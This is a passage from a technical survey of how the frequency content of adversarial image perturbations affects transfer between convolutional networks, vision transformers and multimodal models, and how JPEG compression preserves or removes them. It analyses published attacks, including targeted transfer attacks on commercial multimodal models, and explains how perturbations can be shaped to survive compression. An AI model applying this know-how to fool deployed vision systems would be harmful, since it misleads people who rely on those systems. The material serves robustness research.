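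However, attention smooths variation between patches, not between pixels. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, which can represent at most 7 cycles per image. Finer patterns fall inside the patches. The model's first layer turns each patch's 768 pixel values into 768 numbers, so it can preserve all of that detail. Attention also averages very little when it puts nearly all its weight on one patch, and each layer adds its input back to its output, which carries unsmoothed variation forward. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone which image frequencies a transformer is sensitive to.

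### Filtering adversarial images

Chen and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers by blurring adversarial images. They computed PGD perturbations for each model with a budget of 8/255, passed the whole perturbed image through a low-pass filter, and gave the result back to the same model. They widened the filter in steps and compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on natural images filtered the same way.

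The four convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. With a narrow filter, accuracy was almost the same on adversarial and natural images. As the filter widened, accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on natural images kept rising to its normal level. The widening filter evidently let through the coarse content of the images before the most harmful part of the perturbation.

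The three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) also showed a rise and a fall, but the fall began at lower frequencies. Even with narrow filters, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on natural ones. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with three other attacks. They concluded that perturbations harm convolutional networks through middle and high frequencies, and transformers through low and middle frequencies.

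The early gap may partly reflect how well each family classifies blurred images. For example, Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was only 15 points better than guessing on natural CIFAR-10 images with frequencies above 7 cycles removed, which left an attack little accuracy to take away. A model that classifies blurred images more accurately has more accuracy to lose, so it can show a larger gap even if the two perturbations are equally strong at low frequencies.

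Image size could also distort the comparison. ViT-B/16 would divide a 32-pixel picture into only four patches, so researchers usually enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels for this model. Enlarging adds no real detail, so the picture's content stays at or below 16 cycles, the lowest seventh of the new frequency range. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the pictures and measured the filter's width against the larger size, a "low-frequency" filter for the transformers would have kept everything in the original picture.

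Another test kept the photograph intact by swapping frequencies instead of removing them. The frequencies inside the filter came from the adversarial image and the rest from the natural image. An ordinary ResNet-18 lost accuracy gradually as the adversarial part grew, and the middle and high frequencies caused most of the loss. This is better evidence than the blurring test, but it covers only one architecture and no transformer.

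### Reconciling this with gradient measurements

These results seem to conflict with measurements in which ImageNet convolutional networks were most sensitive to low to middle frequencies. The dataset explains some of the difference, since CIFAR-10 models are more sensitive to fine detail than ImageNet models. But it can't explain all of the difference, because Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues had found that a ResNet-18 was most sensitive to low to middle frequencies.

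The number of coefficients in each frequency band probably explains much of the rest. A circular filter a quarter as wide as the image keeps about 5% of the coefficients. If a perturbation has equal energy at every frequency, the filter keeps only 5% of its energy, or 22% of its L2 norm. What remains may do little harm even if the model is very sensitive to each of those frequencies. Maiya and colleagues instead gave each frequency the full perturbation budget in turn. Their test measured how much damage an attacker could do at each frequency, while the filtering test measured how much of an unrestricted attack's damage came from the frequencies it kept. A convolutional network can therefore be most sensitive to individual low frequencies even when most of the damage comes from high frequencies, because there are far more of them.

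The same arithmetic affects the gradient measurements in *Season*, a 2026 paper on attacks that transfer between architectures. The paper reports that the high-frequency part of the input gradient has 1.75 times the energy of the low-frequency part for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only 0.88 times for ViT-B/16. This means about 64% of the ResNet's gradient energy is high-frequency, versus 47% of the transformer's.

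The ratio depends on where the low band ends, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that the ResNet is more sensitive to fine detail, though comparing the two models is still informative. Season's attack separates the bands with a small Gaussian blur. If the measurement used the same blur, a gradient with equal energy at every frequency would have a ratio of about 9. By that standard, both models would be more sensitive to coarse patterns, the transformer more strongly so, which would agree with the earlier ImageNet measurements.

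These experiments show the frequencies at which each model is vulnerable to perturbations made for it, but they don't test whether those perturbations transfer to other models. Two models can be sensitive to the same frequencies but to different patterns within them.

### Smoothing the gradient

Season also provides a fairly direct test of whether coarser perturbations transfer better to transformers, although that was not its purpose. Two of its baseline attacks, the momentum iterative method (MI) and the translation-invariant method (TI), differ mainly in that TI convolves the gradient with a fixed smoothing kernel before each step. This is meant to approximate averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the image, but it also weakens the high frequencies.

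Both attacks used ResNet-50 as the source model and ran for ten steps on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table lists their success rates on eight undefended targets.

| Target | Type | MI | TI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 90.4% | 75.2% | −15.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 85.2% | 72.3% | −13.0 |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 77.4% | 64.7% | −12.7 |
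| MobileNet-V2 | Convolutional | 76.7% | 67.4% | −9.3 |
| GoogLeNet | Convolutional | 67.7% | 53.3% | −14.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.0 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 45.7% | 31.6% | −14.1 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Patches without attention | 37.2% | 34.4% | −2.8 |
| Average | | 63.7% | 53.5% | −10.2 |

Smoothing a ResNet's gradient made no difference to the success rate on ViT-B/16 and lowered it by 14 points on Swin-T. If the gradient's fine detail were useless against transformers, smoothing should have raised the success rate by freeing up budget for the coarse patterns. In terms of the overlap condition, smoothing reduced the useful overlap with ViT-B/16 by about the same proportion as the gradient's length, and reduced the overlap with nearly every other target by a larger proportion. This extends Sharma and colleagues' finding that low frequencies don't help between undefended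 models to a source and target with very different architectures.

The simple account is partly right about the relative sizes of the losses, since ViT-B/16 lost much less than the convolutional networks. But the losses do not depend consistently on attention. Swin-T, which uses attention, lost as much as a convolutional network, and Mixer-B/16 lost little without it. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 both divide the image into 16-pixel patches and combine information from the whole image in every block. Swin-T starts with 4-pixel patches and applies attention within small windows. Patch size and how much of the image each layer covers may therefore matter more than attention, though three models are too few to settle this.

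### Keeping both bands

Season's own method keeps the high frequencies and handles them separately. It blurs the gradient to get a low-frequency branch, and subtracts that from the original to get a high-frequency branch:

$$g^L = K_\sigma * g, \qquad g^H = g - g^L.$$

The blur has a width of one pixel, so the low branch keeps most of the signal up to about 40 cycles across a 224-pixel image. This range includes part of what other papers call the middle band. Each branch has its own scaling, momentum and signed steps. The method then removes any part of the high-frequency perturbation that points along the low-frequency one, adds the two and clips the result to the budget.

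In a test on 1,024 images, splitting the gradient in this way raised the attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and barely changed it on ResNet-101. This supports the importance of coarse patterns better than the TI result does, because the split gives those patterns more influence without discarding the fine ones. But the split also lets a pixel move twice as far in one iteration as in the baseline, because each branch takes a full step.

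Season also multiplies the high-frequency gradient by 1 at the least important pixels and by 0.7 everywhere else, to push fine texture into the background. According to the published equations, these weights should affect the perturbation only slightly, through the scaling of the branch. The weights stay fixed throughout the attack, and the update uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, which doesn't change when a pixel's gradient is multiplied by the same positive number at every step. Yet adding the weights reportedly improved success on ResNet-101 by 2.2 points, so some detail outside the equations was probably responsible.

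Season raised the average success of eight baseline attacks by 6.6 points. Much of this increase came from TI, which gained about 15.5 points, and SI, which averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image and gained about 16. The other six attacks gained 3.6 points on average. A second set of tests used five convolutional sources, two budgets and two of the baselines, MI and DI. DI randomly resizes and pads the image. In these tests, Season changed success by between −0.6 and +3.6 points, with an average gain of 1.1.

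Adding Season to TI raised the share of images that fooled ViT-B/16 from 29.3% to 40.4%, compared with 34.8% for Season with MI. TI weakens the finest detail, and Season then rescales whatever remains above its own blur, which must be mostly middle frequencies. This suggests that middle frequencies matter for transfer to ViT-B/16 and that heavy smoothing makes poor use of them, although Season did not test the bands separately.

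### Attacks that start from transformers

The picture is similar when the source is a transformer. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, argue that transformers trained on the same data share a reliance on low and middle frequencies, while their responses to high frequencies differ. Their attack therefore amplifies the coarser patterns in the image before computing the gradient. It adds random noise to the image, takes the DCT, and multiplies each coefficient $X$ by

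$$1 + \gamma E(X),$$

where $E$ is the normalised size of the coefficient and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Since photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, those receive most of the boost. A second component weakens gradients inside the source model that seem peculiar to it.

With ViT-B/16 as the source and a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled CaiT-S/24, another transformer, on 81.5% of images and ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on 35.9%. The momentum iterative method fooled them on 53.7% and 16.0%. GNS-HFA, an earlier attack that amplifies high frequencies, also beat the momentum method, with 65.7% and 25.9%. On average, the new attack beat GNS-HFA by 7.2 points on other transformers and 2.3 points on convolutional networks. Boosting low frequencies may therefore be somewhat better than boosting high ones when both models are transformers, but much of the improvement over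 plain momentum could come from features that the two attacks share, such as random changes to the input.

A test of the separate components supports the same conclusion. The frequency component alone raised average success on transformers from 46.6% to 72.6%, and on undefended convolutional networks from 30.5% to 56.2%. These gains are almost identical, whereas a frequency preference specific to transformers should have produced a larger gain against them. The component also includes the random noise and a random mask, so the test can't isolate the effect of the boost.

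The results for different boost strengths come closer to isolating it. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the success rate on CaiT-S/24 was 77.4% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 74.8% at 0.75, 81.5% at 1 and 67.6% at 1.5. The strength of the boost clearly matters, but the irregular pattern suggests that at least part of the variation is noise, and that emphasising coarse patterns too heavily lowers the success rate.

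Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue for paying more attention to high frequencies. They studied attacks that suppress features that are important to the source model, estimating each feature's importance by averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image. They added noise to the high-frequency DCT coefficients of those copies, using Inception-v3, a convolutional network, as the source. The resulting perturbations transferred better to seven other models, and the benefit grew as the noise covered more of the spectrum. The largest noisy region contained 64% of the coefficients, including everything above about 30 cycles along both axes.

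They took this as evidence that disrupting high frequencies helps transfer. However, the noise affected only the choice of features, and they did not confine the final perturbation to any frequency band. The result can also be read the opposite way, because a feature that stays important across many copies with different high-frequency noise probably doesn't depend much on high frequencies. Averaging over such copies could therefore steer the attack towards coarser features.

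### Multimodal models

Recent attacks on multimodal models, which take both images and text, give smoothing its best results in this setting. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* describes a targeted attack that makes a model describe one picture as if it were another. It computes perturbations on three CLIP image encoders, all transformers, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. On the view that source-specific noise is mostly at high frequencies, it multiplies each DCT coefficient of the gradient by

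$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^p,$$

where $d$ runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. This weakens high frequencies gradually. At the default $p = 1.5$, a coefficient halfway along the range keeps 35% of its strength.

The table gives average success for different values of $p$, on six models and 100 pairs of images. Larger values remove more fine detail.

| $p$ | No filter | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
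|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 53.5% |

Moderate filtering increased success, but strong filtering reduced it. The exact peak is uncertain because the mildest filter did worse than no filter, which suggests random variation of a few points. The decline under strong filtering is too large for that variation to explain. If the high frequencies contained only source-specific noise, stronger filtering should not have reduced success so much.

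In a larger test with 1,000 pairs, the filter raised success from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. The paper reports that the filter does not bring the same improvement when the source is a single CLIP encoder. This fits poorly with the explanation based on source-specific noise, because averaging over three encoders should already cancel some of that noise, so a single encoder should benefit more.

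The attack also uses high frequencies. Its loss function compares the two pictures using the features that vary most rapidly from patch to patch. This variation is in the model's internal representation, so the perturbation can still be smooth, and "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" can describe different parts of the same method.

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, low- and high-frequency attacks at 8/255 succeeded about equally often (79% and 82%), and an unrestricted attack reached 81%. These were white-box attacks on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, so they show that an attacker with full access to this model can succeed in either band, but they don't measure transfer.

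The rates may also be similar because the model's answers change so easily. Random noise in either band changed about half of them, while shifting the image slightly changed the answer in only about 6% of trials. When a model is this unstable under noise and the budget is this large, most attacks will succeed, so a difference between bands is hard to see. Smaller budgets would make any difference easier to see, as they did in Nie and colleagues' tests on CLIP.

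### The shape of the budget

*Frame the adversary* (NeurIPS 2026) offers a different explanation for transfer. It argues that the choice between high and low frequencies matters less than the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. Its attack replaces the usual budget with

$$\delta^{\top} M \delta \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad M = \Psi^{*} D \Psi.$$

The matrix $\Psi$ measures how well the perturbation matches a large set of Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre, and $D$ gives each function a weight. If $M$ were the identity matrix, this would be an ordinary ℓ2 budget, and the allowed set would be a ball. With unequal entries, the set is an ellipsoid, which allows longer perturbations in some directions than in others. Each step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $M$, which weights the step toward the directions where longer perturbations are allowed.

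The researchers compared this attack with AutoAttack and a PGD attack that works through the Fourier transform. They computed perturbations on each of several ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and transformers, and tested them on the others. The table gives average transfer success at two budgets.

| Attack | Ordinary models, 4/255 | Ordinary models, 8/255 | Defended models, 4/255 | Defended models, 8/255 |
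|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor-based | 74.5% | 75.4% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 44.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 42.7% | 32.1% | 39.7% |

The difference is very large, but the perturbations may not have been the same size. The two baselines had an ordinary ℓ∞ limit, and the researchers scaled the ellipsoid to have the same volume as the set of perturbations this limit allows. Shapes with the same volume can reach very different distances from their centres. In two dimensions, a square with sides of 2 reaches 1.4 units at its corners, while an ellipse with the same area that is 100 times as long as it is wide reaches 11.3 units. An attacker searches for the most damaging direction, so the ellipsoid's longest directions can matter far more than its volume.

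The effect of doubling the budget fits this concern. The baselines improved by roughly 8 to 11 points, while the Gabor-based attack hardly changed. Its perturbations may already have been so large at the smaller budget that raising the limit made no difference, or its 20 steps may never have reached the limit. Either way, the nominal budgets are a poor guide to the size of the perturbations. The paper reports that its example images stay structurally closer to the originals than the baselines' images do, but a few examples can't replace a comparison across the whole test set at equal perturbation length or visibility.

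The comparison can't show that a perturbation's shape matters more than its frequency band, because AutoAttack is designed to defeat the model it is computed on and the baselines include neither a momentum attack nor a low-pass attack.

The reported settings suggest that the shape itself selects a frequency band. For 224-pixel images, the transform uses a window as wide as the image and only two wave frequencies along each axis, 0 and 112 cycles. With a window this wide, the transform responds almost entirely to frequencies within about a cycle of those two. If the implementation follows these settings, $M$ is large for the very coarsest and finest patterns and tiny in between, with its minimum at around 56 cycles along each axis. The budget would then leave intermediate frequencies almost unrestricted, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $M$ would concentrate the perturbation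 there. The high transfer rates could therefore come from a large perturbation near the upper end of the middle band.

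## What JPEG compression does to a perturbation

JPEG divides an image into small blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. The rounding usually removes faint changes to fine detail, because most blocks contain little fine detail and JPEG rounds it coarsely. Faint changes to coarse patterns usually survive, because they add to much larger values that JPEG stores more precisely. This is the main reason low-frequency perturbations survive compression, whichever classifier receives the image.

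### From pixels to rounded coefficients

The format's specification, ITU's *Recommendation T.81* (1992), comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. It leaves some choices to software, including how to represent colour. A typical encoder works as follows:

1. It converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y (luma), and two colour values, Cb and Cr (chroma).
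2. It halves the width and height of the Cb and Cr channels, usually by averaging each 2×2 group of values. This is chroma subsampling.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, which centres the range on zero.
4. It applies the DCT to each block, producing 64 coefficients.
5. It divides each coefficient by a step size from the quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
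6. It packs these whole numbers into a file without further loss.

The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, reverses the DCT, adds 128 and limits the result to the range 0–255. It then enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, give the usual colour conversion:

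$$\begin{aligned} Y &= 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,\\ C_b &= 128 - 0.1687R - 0.3313G + 0.5B,\\ C_r &= 128 + 0.5R - 0.4187G - 0.0813B. \end{aligned}$$

The DCT in step 4 has the same scaling as the one introduced earlier, so it preserves a perturbation's energy.

Frequencies within a block correspond only roughly to frequencies across the whole image. Wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over eight pixels, which corresponds to $14k$ cycles across a 224-pixel image. Lower-frequency patterns barely vary within a block, so they appear mainly as differences in average brightness between blocks. For example, a wave of 3 cycles across the image has about 96% of its energy in the block averages.

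### The quantisation table

This is the standard luminance table from Annex K of the specification. Each entry is the step size for one coefficient. Horizontal frequency increases from left to right and vertical frequency from top to bottom, so the top-left entry applies to the block's average brightness and the bottom-right entry to its finest detail.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
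| **0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| **1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| **3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| **4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| **7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

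The steps reflect what people can see, and ITU offers the table only as an example. Much software uses it anyway and scales it by a quality factor (QF). The usual scaling rule appears in libjpeg-turbo's *jcparam.c*, a source file from a widely used JPEG library. For a quality factor $Q$ and a table entry $T$, the step $q$ is

$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{T S + 50}{100} \right\rfloor, \qquad S = \begin{cases} 5000/Q & \text{if } Q < 50,\\ 200 - 2Q & \text{if } Q \ge 50. \end{cases}$$

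The step is at least 1 and, in ordinary (baseline) JPEG files, at most 255. QF 50 uses the table as printed. QF 75, the library's default, roughly halves every step, and QF 25 doubles them, up to the limit. At QF 100 every step is 1. The image can still change slightly, because the encoder rounds the coefficients and the decoder rounds the pixels, as *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) explains. The quality factor is a software convention, so two programs with different tables can compress differently at the same setting.

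### When a change survives rounding

The DCT is linear. If an image has a coefficient $c$ and the perturbation adds $\Delta$ to it, the perturbed image has the coefficient $c + \Delta$. After compression and decoding, the two images differ at that frequency by

$$D = q\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{c+\Delta}{q}\right) - q\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right).$$

The image's own coefficient therefore matters, as well as the step and the size of the change. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) splits $c$ into a multiple of the step and a remainder. The remainder determines whether a small change moves the rounded coefficient to the next value.

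At QF 50, the quantization step is 10 for a low-frequency wave with one horizontal cycle per block, so a clean coefficient of 123 rounds to 120. A perturbation that adds 8 raises the coefficient to 131, which rounds to 130, so the decoded value increases by 10.

With a different remainder, the change can disappear. If the coefficient were 126, both the clean value and the perturbed value of 134 would round to 130. But of the ten whole numbers from 120 to 129, only 125 and 126 lose the change this way. The other eight shift by 10, so the average shift is 8, the same as the original change.

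This holds when the image's coefficients span many steps, because their remainders are spread roughly evenly. If $\Delta$ is positive and smaller than $q$, the decoded value rises by $q$ with probability $\Delta/q$ and otherwise stays the same, so the average rise is $\Delta$. The change in each coefficient is too large or too small, but a 224×224 image has 784 blocks, and much of this error averages out across them. To a first approximation, the low-frequency part of the perturbation keeps its overlap with the target model's gradient.

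At the highest frequency, the step is 99, so a coefficient of 5 rounds to 0. A change of 8 raises it to 13, which also rounds to 0, so the change disappears. The same happens whenever the clean and perturbed coefficients are both within half a step of zero, which here is 49.5.

### Why a change of 8 is typical

Suppose a perturbation changes the brightness of every pixel by +8 or −8 levels, matching the common budget of 8/255. Its energy in one block is $64 \times 8^2 = 4{,}096$. If the 64 coefficients share this energy equally, each receives 64 units of energy and so changes by +8 or −8.

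As a starting point, it is reasonable to assume that an unrestricted attack spreads its perturbation equally across the 64 frequencies of a JPEG block. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the block coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found them scattered almost randomly across all 64. This agrees with the roughly flat PGD spectrum that Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

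The results for the same two examples change with the quality factor. The last column gives the number of luminance frequencies at which a change of 8 is less than half a quantization step, and so would be rounded to zero if the image's own coefficient were zero.

| QF | Low-frequency step | 123 → | 131 → | High-frequency step | 5 → | 13 → | Frequencies where 8 is under half a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
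| 25 | 20 | 120 | 140 | 198 | 0 | 0 | 64 of 64 |
| 50 | 10 | 120 | 130 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 53 of 64 |
| 75 | 5 | 125 | 130 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 43 of 64 |
| 90 | 2 | 124 | 132 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 18 of 64 |

At QF 75, the low-frequency value in this example shifts by 5. With other remainders it would shift by 10, and the average shift is still 8. The high-frequency change still vanishes at QF 75, but at QF 90 it survives and grows from 8 to 20, so mild compression gives little protection even against fine perturbations.

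Heavy compression makes the low-frequency part of the perturbation noisier without reducing it on average. With a quantization step of 20, a change of 8 becomes either 0 or 20, and the standard deviation of the result is about 10, compared with 4 for a step of 10.

### Between the two cases

Most coefficients fall somewhere between these extremes. To estimate how much of a small change survives, we need to know how often the image's coefficient lies close enough to a rounding boundary for the change to push it across. Each crossing moves the decoded value by a full step. If $f$ is the probability density of the image's coefficients at a given frequency, the average share of a small change that survives is

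$$G = q \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} f\!\left(\left(k+\tfrac12\right)q\right).$$

Li, Ng and colleagues (2014), in *JPEG Noises beyond the First Compression Cycle*, describe the standard model of these coefficients. Except for the block average, they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the sum simplifies to

$$G = \frac{x}{\sinh x}, \qquad x = \frac{q}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

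| Spread of the image's coefficients, $\sigma$ | Average share of a small change that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 steps | 98% |
| 1 step | 92% |
| 1/2 step | 73% |
| 1/4 step | 34% |
| 1/10 step | 1% |

A perturbation's survival therefore depends on the size of the image's coefficients relative to the quantization step, and frequency affects both. Guo and colleagues note that JPEG exploits the concentration of image content at low frequencies. If amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, the coefficients' spread falls by a factor of seven from horizontal wave 1 to wave 7, while the step rises from 11 to 61. Measured in steps, the spread falls almost 40-fold. If it were four steps at wave 1, it would be about a tenth of a step at wave 7, and the share of the perturbation that survives would drop from 99% to about 1%.

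The block average has the widest range, from −1,024 to 1,016, which is more than 120 quantization steps at QF 50. Perturbations that vary very slowly across the image mostly change these averages, so they should survive best.

The formula also shows why a low-frequency perturbation is hard to remove with JPEG. The quantization step would have to be several times larger than the spread of the image's own coefficients, so most of those would round to zero too. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) also say, in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, that low-frequency perturbations remain after compression and that rounding coarsely enough to remove them damages the image.

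### High-frequency changes that survive

A Laplace distribution averages over blocks that differ greatly. A patch of clear sky has almost no fine detail, while grass or woven cloth can have large high-frequency coefficients. Suppose a block of grass has a coefficient of 45 where the quantization step is 99. The clean value rounds to 0, but a change of 8 raises it to 53, which rounds to 99, so compression makes the change about twelve times larger.

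If the high-frequency coefficients in textured blocks span several quantization steps, changes to them survive on average, as low-frequency changes do. Prakash and colleagues observed that an iterative attack altered every part of an image except where pixels were already at their limits. JPEG would remove much of the fine perturbation from such an image's smooth areas and leave more in its textured ones. Overall losses can be modest. *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports that 56.5% of high-frequency energy survived in a four-image test at QF 50.

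A perturbation can also survive in a smooth block if its energy is concentrated in a few frequencies. Vertical stripes that alternate between +8 and −8 meet the 8/255 budget and have one of the highest frequencies an image can hold. They have the same total energy as any other ±8 pattern, but 82% of it is in horizontal wave 7, whose coefficient changes by 58. The step for that coefficient is 61 at QF 50, so if the coefficient was near zero, the change rounds to 61 and survives almost exactly.

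Liu and colleagues show that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no coefficient in a block changes by more than $8\varepsilon$, or 64 when $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels. A quantization step would have to exceed 128 to guarantee removing every such change, even where the image's own coefficient is zero, but the largest luminance step at QF 50 is 121. JPEG removes ordinary high-frequency perturbations because their energy is spread over many small coefficients, and an attacker can avoid spreading it this way.

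### Errors that rounding adds

Rounding also changes an image that has no perturbation. Li and colleagues show that when a coefficient spans many steps of size $q$, the rounding error is spread almost evenly between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, with variance $q^2/12$. At low frequencies this error can be a substantial fraction of the perturbation. Its standard deviation is 2.9 for a step of 10 and 4.6 for a step of 16, compared with a typical perturbation of 8.

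At high frequencies, most coefficients round to zero, so the error is the detail lost from the image itself. Compression can therefore change an image at all frequencies, even when it preserves the low-frequency perturbation on average.

Unlike the perturbation, JPEG's rounding errors are not aligned with a model's gradient, so their effects on the loss should partly cancel. They can still change the predicted label of an image close to a decision boundary, or disrupt a perturbation that depends on precise relationships between coefficients.

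Liu and colleagues point out a more direct problem, which is that a small perturbation can push a coefficient across a rounding boundary and produce a change larger than itself. With a step of 10, for example, changing a coefficient from 124 to 126 moves its decoded value from 120 to 130. They see this as a reason JPEG defends poorly. When the remainders are evenly spread, rounding does not increase the average change, because most changes of 2 disappear, but it makes the effect on a particular image harder to predict.

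Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied perturbations that make it harder for an image generator to learn a new object from a few photographs. They found that JPEG compression made the sizes and frequencies of the perturbations more like those of ordinary image signals. This is consistent with JPEG removing high frequencies and adding rounding errors. Compression alone was not enough for the generator to learn the object.

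### What happens to colour

Chroma subsampling affects only the part of a perturbation that changes colour. Averaging pairs of neighbouring values across a 224-pixel image keeps 98% of the amplitude of a horizontal wave with 14 cycles, 71% with 56 cycles and none with 112. A wave between 56 and 112 cycles is too fine for the smaller channel, so what remains after averaging becomes a coarser pattern. For example, a wave of 84 cycles keeps 38% of its amplitude but becomes a wave of 28 cycles. Averaging over 2×2 groups removes about three-quarters of the energy of a colour perturbation that varies independently from pixel to pixel.

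JPEG then rounds the remaining colour values much more coarsely than the brightness values. The standard chrominance table uses a step of 17 for the average colour, but 51 of its 64 steps are 99. Each subsampled block also covers 16×16 pixels of the original image, so a given wave number represents half the frequency it would in the luma channel. At QF 50, a horizontal wave of 28 cycles is rounded in steps of 10 if it changes brightness and 99 if it changes colour. Low- and middle-frequency perturbations therefore survive much better in brightness than in colour.

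How much this matters depends on how correlated the red, green and blue changes are. If all three change by the same amount, the chroma values don't change. If their signs are independent, Y, Cb and Cr each change by about two-thirds as much as a single colour channel.

Pestana and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images and found that Y changed about one and a half times as much as either chroma channel, a ratio between these two extremes. The ratio is only a rough guide, because their measured change in Y rose by about a third when the FGSM budget quadrupled, when it would more naturally have risen fourfold. *Perception Matters* (2020) found a stronger imbalance in attacks on fake-face detectors, with brightness changes clustered around ±5.5 levels and colour changes peaking around zero.

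Zhang and Gao also found much smaller coefficients in Cb and Cr than in Y, and attributed the difference to subsampling. The difference could also arise before subsampling if the perturbation usually changed red, green and blue in the same direction.

Very gradual colour changes across an image can survive both subsampling and rounding. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) cites earlier work on images altered to prevent models from learning from them. In that work, JPEG countered high-frequency perturbations and conversion to greyscale countered low-frequency ones. Greyscale would counter the low-frequency perturbations if they were mostly colour changes.

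### Compressing an image again

Saving a JPEG a second time with the same steps and block positions changes it very little, because its coefficients are already multiples of the steps, apart from small errors from the decoder's pixel rounding. A first save with a step of 10 introduces an error with a variance of 100/12. Li and colleagues show that the variance of the error from the second save is at most 1/12 for steps of 2 or more. The same holds if each old step is a whole-number multiple of the new one. Whatever part of a perturbation survives the first save should therefore survive further saves with the same settings almost intact.

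Many photographs are already JPEGs before an attacker alters them. If the attacker adds a perturbation without moving the blocks, and someone then compresses the image with the original steps, the remainders are all close to zero instead of evenly spread. Any change smaller than half a step therefore vanishes, even at low frequencies. With a step of 16 and a stored coefficient of 112, a change of 7 disappears, while a change of 9 rounds up to 16. Liu and colleagues use this in a defence that compresses the image before and after the attacker can alter it.

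Survival is less regular when the second save uses different steps from the first. Suppose the first save rounds a coefficient to a multiple of 10 and the second rounds it to a multiple of 16. The value 130 then becomes 128, but 140 and 150 both become 144. A perturbation that moved the coefficient from 140 to 150 is lost, while one that moved it from 130 to 140 grows from 10 to 16. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) uses the periodic patterns that this double rounding leaves in the coefficients to detect edited images.

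A random crop also moves the block boundaries with probability 63/64, because only one of the 64 possible offsets matches the old grid. *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes repeated compression on the same grid from compression on a shifted one. On a shifted grid, each new block mixes parts of several old ones, so its coefficients are no longer multiples of the old quantization steps and the encoder adds new rounding errors. A smooth perturbation still has mostly low frequencies on the new grid and should survive on average, but one tuned to the rounding boundaries of particular blocks may not.

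### Resizing, blur and other formats

The argument also applies to other operations, to different degrees. The comparisons below are based on how each operation works, not on measured attack results.

Resizing and blurring also favour low frequencies, but in a simpler way. Both are linear, apart from the final rounding of pixels, so their effect on the perturbation does not depend on the photograph. Halving an image by averaging has the same effect as chroma subsampling, but on brightness as well as colour. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, applied to a 224-pixel image, keeps about 93% of a wave's amplitude at 14 cycles across the image, 29% at 56 cycles and less than 1% at 112.

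These operations weaken a high-frequency perturbation and the photograph's own fine detail by the same proportion, even if the perturbation is strong or lies on a textured area. JPEG can preserve a perturbation in those cases, and it can keep a strong edge while removing a faint pattern at the same frequency.

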